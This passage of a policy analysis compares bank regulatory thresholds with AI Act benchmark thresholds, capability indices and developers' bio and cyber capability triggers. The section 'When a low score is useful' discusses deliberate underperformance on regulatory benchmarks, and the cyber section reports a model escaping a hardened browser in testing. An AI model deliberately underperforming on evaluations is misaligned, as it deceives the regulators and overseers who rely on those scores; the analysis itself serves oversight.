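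Regulators have since moved towards higher thresholds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" on risk management from $50 billion to $700 billion. PolicyRisk reports that this would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8. The Fed's March 2026 capital proposals would adjust some dollar thresholds for inflation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Barr cast the Fed board's only vote against the proposals.

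Bowman wants to go further and link thresholds to nominal GDP, which includes both inflation and economic growth, as Banking Dive reported in January. Bowman argued to a House committee in June that without this link, small, low-risk banks cross thresholds just by growing with the economy and then face rules meant for much larger banks (*Supervision and regulation*, 2026). A Risk.net analysis, *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, estimates that the change would move five banks out of Category III. The $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion and the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion, so a bank with $209 billion in assets would still be in Category IV.

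By December, the Fed was developing a proposal to update fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The proposal would apply only to the Fed's own regulations. Some of those thresholds have been in place for four decades.

### The Basel score

The Basel Committee uses a score with several parts to identify global systemically important banks, usually called G-SIBs. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail. It combines 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20 percent:

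- Size is the bank's total exposures, a measure that includes some commitments not on its balance sheet.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity covers its claims and liabilities outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness covers what it is owed by other financial firms, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability measures services that customers would struggle to replace. They are holding assets for clients, processing payments, underwriting new shares and bonds, and trading.
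- Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value because they have no market price, and certain securities that the bank may sell.

For each indicator, the bank's amount is divided by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / sample total

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. A category's score is usually the simple average of its indicator scores, but in the substitutability category, asset custody and payments each count for a third, and underwriting and trading each count for a sixth. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

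Here is the calculation for an invented bank.

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims 130, liabilities 110 | 120 |
| Interconnectedness | Financial-system assets 180, financial-system liabilities 180, securities issued 150 | 170 |
| Substitutability | Custody 900, payments 750, underwriting 300, trading 300 | 650, capped at 500 |
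| Complexity | Derivatives 240, hard-to-value assets 150, securities 120 | 170 |

The five category scores add up to 1,160, so their average, which is the overall score, is 232. The cut-off for a G-SIB is 130, and each bucket above it is 100 points wide. A separate chapter of the Basel rules sets the extra capital requirements at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for the first four buckets and 3.5 percent for the fifth. Risk-weighted assets are assets counted more heavily the riskier they are. A score of 232 is just inside the second bucket, so if the bank has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €9 billion of extra capital.

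The Basel Committee added the cap of 500 because the substitutability category was affecting scores more than intended. As a side effect, the invented bank could cut its custody business by a third without lowering its score, because the uncapped result would still be 550.

Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee expects exceptions to be rare and wants verifiable evidence for them. Supervisors are not allowed to consider how likely the bank is to fail, or how well its home country could handle a failure. The European Commission likewise disregards safeguards when it classifies AI models. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger evidence to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, which makes it harder for a country to favour its own banks.

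Because each score is a share of the sample, it stays the same if every bank doubles in size. The scores can't add up to more than 10,000, so fewer than 80 banks could reach the cut-off, however large the banking system became. The Committee reviews the method and the cut-off every three years.

The score is far more detailed than a single asset threshold, but it would not have caught Silicon Valley Bank either. A bank with half a percent of the sample total on every indicator would score only 50, and Silicon Valley Bank's share was smaller than that. Its failure was dangerous nationally, partly because depositors saw similar weaknesses at other banks. None of the 13 indicators measures uninsured deposits.

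### How banks respond to thresholds

Banks can stay just below a threshold, which economists call bunching. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used bunching to estimate the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules. They compared the actual distribution of bank sizes around the thresholds with the distribution a model predicted without the thresholds. The more growth a bank gives up to stay below a threshold, the more expensive it must expect the rules to be. The estimated costs were substantial, but much lower than the banks' own figures.

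Banks can also shrink briefly before regulators' measurement date, a practice known as window dressing. The G-SIB score has traditionally used year-end figures. If the invented bank reduces its derivatives score from 240 to 195 in December, its complexity score falls from 170 to 155 and its overall score from 232 to 229. That moves it into the first bucket and lowers its capital requirement by €3 billion. It can rebuild the derivatives business in January.

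There is good evidence that large banks do something like this. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) compared European banks' activities at year-end with those in other quarters. It found that systemically important banks cut back at year-end on a range of activities that count towards the score, and that those with more to gain cut back more. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that American G-SIBs lowered their surcharges mainly by reducing derivatives in the fourth quarter. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year for most indicators. Averages make window dressing much harder, but they also take longer to reflect rapid growth like Silicon Valley Bank's.

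AI developers have fewer opportunities for window dressing than banks, because they can't remove operations from a finished training run and put them back later. They can still stop just below a threshold, but this bunching would be hard to detect statistically. The United States has thousands of banks, but only about 30 public models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, and the EU's 30 percent margin of error would blur any cluster just below the threshold.

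### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hacker and colleagues describe finance as a clear, quantitative but incomplete precedent for AI regulation. They cite Palumbo's concern that the EU's rules on AI and online platforms leave more to political discretion than financial regulation, which has relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators. For example, the criteria in the AI Act's Annex XIII have no weights and no overall cut-off, so two officials could reach different decisions from the same facts.

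An AI version of the Basel score would make those decisions easier to predict. It could combine compute, test results and the number of users, much as Hooker's proposed risk index would. But regulators would need totals for the whole industry, and developers keep many of the figures secret. Anyone can repeat the Basel calculation because the Basel Committee publishes its totals and cut-offs and large banks must disclose their indicators. Choosing the weights for an AI score would also be a problem. Basel's weights of 20 percent for each of five categories are simple, but they are a convention and don't estimate how much each category contributes to a crisis.

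Bank assets are better understood as a measure than training compute. Accountants have settled most questions about what counts as an asset, which is not yet true of compute. But an accurate measure can still be of limited use. Regulators knew the size of Silicon Valley Bank well enough, and they could infer little from it about how fast its depositors could leave.

Bank assets also tend to change more slowly than training compute. If the economy grows 5 percent a year in money terms, it outgrows a threshold updated every five years by about 28 percent between updates. If the largest AI training runs grew fourfold a year, they would outgrow a compute threshold by that much in about two months. Linking a threshold to growth also makes more sense for banks than for AI, because the failure of a $200 billion bank matters less to a larger economy. A dangerous AI model doesn't become safer when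 a competitor trains a bigger one.

Bank regulators can also learn from failures. More than 500 American banks have failed since 2008, although few were large enough to threaten the financial system. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes to test a threshold against. Even in banking, it is still unsettled whether the 2018 threshold was too high, despite a large failure and several investigations, so a single AI disaster might not settle the right compute threshold either.

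The comparison is weakest on interconnection. Supervisors can add up the debts between banks because each is a contract for a stated sum, but AI models have no debts to one another. The nearest counterpart is dependence, such as the number of hospitals or payment companies that would have to stop work if a model failed, and how quickly they could switch to another. The companies that use the model hold much of that information, and regulators cannot infer any of it from training compute.

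## Measuring "high-impact capabilities" with benchmarks

Under the EU AI Act, training compute only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, so someone eventually has to measure the capabilities themselves. The Act mentions benchmarks for this purpose but names none and sets no passing score. The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It combines a model's scores on several public benchmarks into one number and compares that number with a chosen reference model's. The study does not state the Commission's position, and its test results date from early 2025.

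### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that researchers widely accept and that cover different general skills. As a rough guide, each should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one engineer no more than three days. The questions should be public if developers are to test their own models. A benchmark also shouldn't be saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling.

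The study suggests six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects with ten possible answers each
- GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each
- MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics collection
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real faults in open-source software for the model to repair
- MLE-bench, engineering tasks in machine learning.

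The last two are expensive to run because the model has to work through many steps with software tools, so the study proposes using only part of each. For SWE-bench Verified, that means 50 of the 500 problems. Using so few problems makes the score much less precise. A model that can solve 70 percent of all such problems would score between about 57 and 83 percent on most random sets of 50.

### Combining four scores into one

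The study's worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, which Hobbhahn and colleagues ran on 33 models. They first standardised the results by subtracting each benchmark's average score and dividing by a measure of how widely its scores were spread. A standardised result shows how far a model is above or below average, so results from easy and hard benchmarks can be compared.

They then used principal component analysis, a method for summarising many measurements with a few. Each model is a point with four coordinates, one per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its overall score, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability. In their data, the first component accounts for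 69 percent of the variation between models, and the next two account for 18 and 6 percent.

The calculation reduces to one line, in which M, G, L and H are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, so each percentage point is a larger share of the gap between models. Because the four tests have nearly equal influence after standardisation, between 23 and 26 percent each, the study offers a simple average as an alternative that is easier to explain.

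OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, 43.9 on GPQA Diamond, 47.6 on MATH Level 5 and 90.2 on HumanEval:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

The study uses GPT-4o as its reference model, so GPT-4o's score of 0.993, calculated with unrounded multipliers, is the threshold. Nine of the 33 models reach it. Mistral Large falls just short at 0.942. Each additional correct answer on GPQA Diamond adds about 0.0165 to a model's score, so the gap is equivalent to slightly more than three of the benchmark's 198 questions.

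### The reference model is a policy choice

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their use of GPT-4o arbitrary and leave the actual choice of model to the enforcement authority, but their results show that the choice matters a lot.

| Reference model | Threshold | Models at or above it, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 14 |

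The Act refers to "the most advanced" models without saying how many there are. The study recommends putting the threshold between the weakest model in that group and the strongest one outside it, so an official must first decide which models belong to the group. That decision can't be made from statistics, because it depends on how many developers the authority can supervise and how much risk it will accept from those it doesn't supervise.

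An authority could reduce disputes by setting the threshold in a gap between models' scores. Among the stronger models, the widest gap was between Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78. With a threshold of 1.55, a few lucky answers wouldn't have changed which side either model fell on, although later models might soon have filled the gap.

Reference models also become outdated quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked 6th of 81 models when it came out and 167th of 248 by December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* shows a similar fall, from 2nd of 148 in November 2025 to 61st of 240 about a year later. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. Each time the threshold rose, some models would lose the "high-impact" label.

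### Testing in tiers

Most models are nowhere near the frontier, so the study proposes stopping early when a result is clearly too low:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A score below 65 percent ends the process, and the model counts as not having high-impact capabilities.
2. The developer runs GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent.
3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

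The percentages are only illustrations, but they work reasonably well on the study's data. Nineteen of the 33 models would have stopped at the first step. The wording of the second step is unclear about whether a model stops if it misses one cut-off or only if it misses both. If missing one is enough, three more would have stopped there. The remaining 11 include all nine models that reach the threshold.

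### Robust rankings, unreliable scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes in the data would reorder the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau. It is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap places, so 1 means the order did not change.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
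| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.98 |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for ranking models, but applying a law requires knowing which side of a threshold each model is on. With errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark, a model's overall score has a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. If the threshold stayed fixed, Mistral Large would pass it about one time in three.

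Differences between testers can matter as much as random errors. Epoch AI reports that the November 2024 GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and 50 percent on MATH Level 5, both higher than in the study. Using those scores would raise the threshold to about 1.18, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11, would no longer reach it. Epoch AI's tests might also have given Qwen a higher score, so a regulator should test all models, including the reference model, in the same way.

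The study tries to ensure this by specifying exactly how to run the tests. Models reason step by step, see no worked examples and answer at a fixed level of randomness, and most results are averages of three runs. Standardizing test conditions is easier for question-and-answer tests than for agents, whose scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

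The most serious fault that Hobbhahn and colleagues report affected DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. It scored −2.66, third from last, because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. Its score of 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro would have ended the tiered process at the first step. If the Commission had relied on this badly configured test, it would have exempted one of the models the law was meant to cover.

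Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that their table may contain other such cases, and it almost certainly does. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 2.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing should score about 10 percent. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly scored 73.3 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview. The study filled in a few missing results with estimates, which may explain the Llama figure. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be far more rigorous. A regulator could catch many of these errors by rejecting any run that scores below chance or leaves many answers unfinished.

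### What happened to the benchmarks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated and MMLU-Pro was close. By December 2026, the best scores Epoch AI listed were 97 percent on GPQA Diamond and 98 percent on MATH Level 5.

Neither of these benchmarks is saturated under the study's rule if the ceiling is 100 percent. But a model that scores 97 percent on GPQA Diamond gets only about six questions wrong, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. Under the study's rule, the regulator can lower the ceiling to allow for such errors, and by now it would have to do so. The combined score also has a ceiling, 4.90 for a perfect result on all four tests, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025.

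Harder tests have also quickly become too easy for leading models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent less than a year later.

SWE-bench Verified lost its value for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws. Some of the automatic tests required a function name that the task didn't mention, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

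That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all but the flawed problems would score about 84 percent, and the best score on Epoch AI's list is 83 percent.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The problems come from public software projects, which developers commonly use as training data. This leakage, usually called contamination, raises scores without making a model better at new work. The study's saturation rule would not detect it, because a contaminated benchmark can stop being informative while scores are still well below 100 percent.

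OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A regulator that updated its benchmarks every six months and had followed OpenAI's recommendation would have had to find another benchmark at the next update.

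The case for public benchmarks is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. Developers can check their own position only if they can see the questions, but published questions end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention hidden test sets as a way to detect this. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that no leaderboard should count without an audit trail, which would include audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner set of problems. A law could require the same of any benchmark it relies on.

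### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's capability scale addresses saturation by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still distinguish between models when older ones no longer do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors worked there.

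The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a shows how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML, where a is 0.08, and 72 percent on ARC-AGI, where a is 0.21.

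Software estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from the available results. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, if enough other models' results link the tests they did take. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is arbitrary, but when the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

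This scale fits the Act's relative definition well. The Commission could, for example, presume that any model within 14 points of the leader has high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend makes 14 points about a year of progress. The best score in December 2026 was 173, so the threshold would be 159. GPT-5.4 Pro, which led in March with nearly 159, would now be on the borderline.

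The index would also help a regulator check whether a compute threshold still works. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations to reach would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year.

As a number in a statute, the index has several weaknesses:

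- **Scores change after the fact.** Epoch AI refits the whole scale as results arrive, so a model's value can shift even when nobody has retested it. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.
- **Many models are too close to separate.** The 90 percent interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 142.6 to 147.3. A threshold of 143 would be inside both.
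- **One number hides specialisation.** Lee reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.
- **The choice of benchmarks affects the result.** Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, although the questions would be the same.

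A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee that a model does ordinary work well, because the index is built from test results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. This matters less for classification, because the Act compares models with each other rather than with employees.

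The Commission could fix some of these weaknesses by running its own version of the index, since Ho and colleagues have published their code. It would freeze the scores on set dates, publish the data behind them and say in advance how it treats a model whose interval includes the threshold. Even then, a developer would need results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The index could therefore confirm or correct a classification based on compute, but it couldn't replace the estimate made before training.

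### When a low score is useful

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a legal threshold based on those scores gives them a reason to want low ones. Epoch AI found that developers' published results on GPQA Diamond matched independent ones, but those developers had no such reason. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get a low score. A developer could train a model to do worse on the chosen tests, or it could test a capable model badly, for example by giving it poor tools.

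Their main answer is that a low score would hurt the developer's reputation, since customers read the same benchmarks and may avoid a model that does poorly. They would also ban developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. Detailed instructions would leave less room for bad testing. If the regulator got a much better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

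These remedies should work against a large drop in scores, but they are much weaker near the threshold. A model with Qwen2.5-72B's score could have fallen below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond by missing seven more questions, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. Epoch AI saw one model's average scores range from 74 to 80 percent across prompts and settings, and considered the differences statistically insignificant. Nobody could distinguish seven deliberate mistakes from bad luck by analyzing the scores alone.

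The tiers make it easier for a developer to underperform on purpose. Gemini 1.5 Flash was well above the threshold overall, but its 68.4 percent on MMLU-Pro was only 3.4 points above the first cut-off. A developer in that position could avoid every later test by doing slightly worse on one benchmark, and customers would hardly notice. If the regulator randomly checked models that stop early, developers would be less tempted to do this.

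Concern for its reputation also will not stop a developer from reporting a low score under the official instructions if it can advertise a higher one obtained with better tools. The regulator's power to overrule a result would not help, because the study limits that power to results from the same methods. Advertised scores should therefore be grounds for a second test.

A model can also score too low unintentionally. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked some benchmark questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, this happened on about 8 percent of tasks. Evaluators had to decide whether to count refusals as failures. If they did, a model that would otherwise score 90 percent would score about 83 percent if it refused 8 percent of the questions at random. The Commission already disregards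 safeguards when it classifies a model, so it should test models without them. This requires access that developers don't normally give outsiders.

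## Writing and testing capability triggers for specific dangers

An overall capability score can't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station. The leading developers use capability triggers, which describe specific dangerous abilities, to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use but lets them choose the wording. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

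### From a sentence to a decision

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model "significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon". To apply that sentence, it has to take several steps:

1. Describe the threat scenario, including who the attacker is, what they already have and what stops them now.
2. State the capability that would remove the obstacle, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work that usually takes years of practice.
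3. Choose tests, such as written questions, trials with real beginners or assessments by experts.
4. Set one score that rules the capability out and a higher one that rules it in.
5. Add a margin, because attackers may find better prompts and tools than the testers did.
6. Name the person who decides when the evidence is mixed.

A rule-out test works best when it is easy. If a model can't answer textbook questions about laboratory methods, it probably can't coach a beginner, but a good score is only weak evidence that it can. A rule-in test has to be hard enough that only a dangerous model would pass.

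Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of beginners complete a set of harmless practice tasks using only the internet, and the developer considers 30 percent dangerous. It thinks better prompts and tools could raise the success rate by half, so it will rule the capability out only if the rate with the model is below 20 percent. In a trial, 9 of 50 beginners with the model succeed, or 18 percent. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 31 percent, so a careful developer couldn't rule the capability out.

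Developers have found the margin especially hard to set. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise number. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its page of policy updates that some early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts.

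At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people responsible for commercial results make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

### The current triggers

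The table quotes the operative words of Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggers and paraphrases Google DeepMind's, which come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has two levels. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

| Trigger | Operative words | Measurable part | Part that needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Beginners' success with and without the model | How much help is significant |
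| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Performance against specialists on separate tasks | Whether success on the parts means success on the whole |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with 2021 tools | Beginners' success with and without the model | What is meaningful, and what 2021 tools would have achieved |
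| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Performance on parts of the work | Nearly everything else |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help in set scenarios | The added harm |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Success against test networks | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
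| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Number of new flaws found and exploited | How many systems are "many" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Success on attack tasks | The added harm |
| Anthropic, automated research | "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress | The observed rate | The expected rate, and how much AI contributed |
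| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | like a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Success on research tasks | Whether the effect is equivalent |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Time between generations | What counts as a generation |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | AI has helped to speed up progress to about twice the 2020–2024 rate | The observed rate | How much AI contributed |

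Anthropic's trigger for automated research is also met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's Critical level is also met by a research agent with superhuman ability. Anthropic's policy has no separate trigger for cyberattacks.

The companies also have different harms in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's thresholds are far lower, so a model able to help an attacker kill 200 people could pose a catastrophic risk under state law without reaching any of OpenAI's triggers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the word's plain meaning and deals with the statutory figures in separate documents.

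A developer may still have to assess a danger after moving it out of one document. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it decided to handle persuasion outside that framework, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess, including harmful manipulation.

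### Biology: known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns weapons that others have already made. The assumed attackers have roughly an undergraduate science degree, and a model could give many such people skills they lack. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The assumed attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the model would replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

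Researchers can test for the lower threshold with beginners and harmless organisms. A complete test for the higher threshold would mean creating the weapon, so they can only examine parts of the work and judge whether a team could combine them.

Anthropic treats a model as reaching the lower threshold when it can't rule out the capability. It first did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it had not established that the model was over the threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic also treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

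Since October 2024, Anthropic has decided whether a model meets a capability trigger by making an argument from all the evidence, rather than by using tests chosen in advance. Fixed tests might miss new risks or set the threshold too low. Anthropic's approach makes good use of expert knowledge, but another reader of the same evidence could reach a different conclusion.

Outside testers provide some check. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model, including one without biological safeguards, which best shows what the model can do. The testers found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. They received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, which left little time for slow methods such as laboratory work.

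Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, they are very unlikely to have leaked into the training data. But with only 21 experiments, each one counts for almost 5 percentage points of the score, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

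### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted hands-on laboratory tasks that together modelled the main steps in producing a virus.

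In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

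The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Models that did very well on written biology questions were much less helpful with laboratory work, so high scores on such questions don't establish that a model has the capability.

The result is much weaker as evidence for ruling out a danger. The completion rates correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the data are roughly compatible with any effect between AI cutting the completion rate to a fifth and nearly tripling it. A company that considered a doubling dangerous couldn't use the trial to show that its model was safe.

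The comparison also differs from the companies' triggers. The control group could use the internet as it was in 2025, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold covers people with science degrees, and help that is useless to a complete beginner may be decisive for them. The models tested were more than a year old by December 2026, so drawing conclusions about current models would require repeating the trial with them.

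### Cyberattack: how OpenAI applied its Critical trigger

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened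 browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence, but the trigger requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's account describes only a few. The experts had to infer that a model able to defeat some of the best-protected software could also defeat much other software. That inference is reasonable, and they would have had to make it whatever the model scored on tests.

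The trigger's consequence was less clear than the finding. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that these safeguards were missing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest run, but continued smaller-scale work. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the finding.

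OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt began only with the finding, by which time it considered its safeguards sufficient. If that reading is right, a developer has a reason to leave a model in the "cannot rule out" category until its safeguards are ready. A better-drafted trigger would impose the duty when the developer fails to rule out the capability.

### Automated research and the word "expected"

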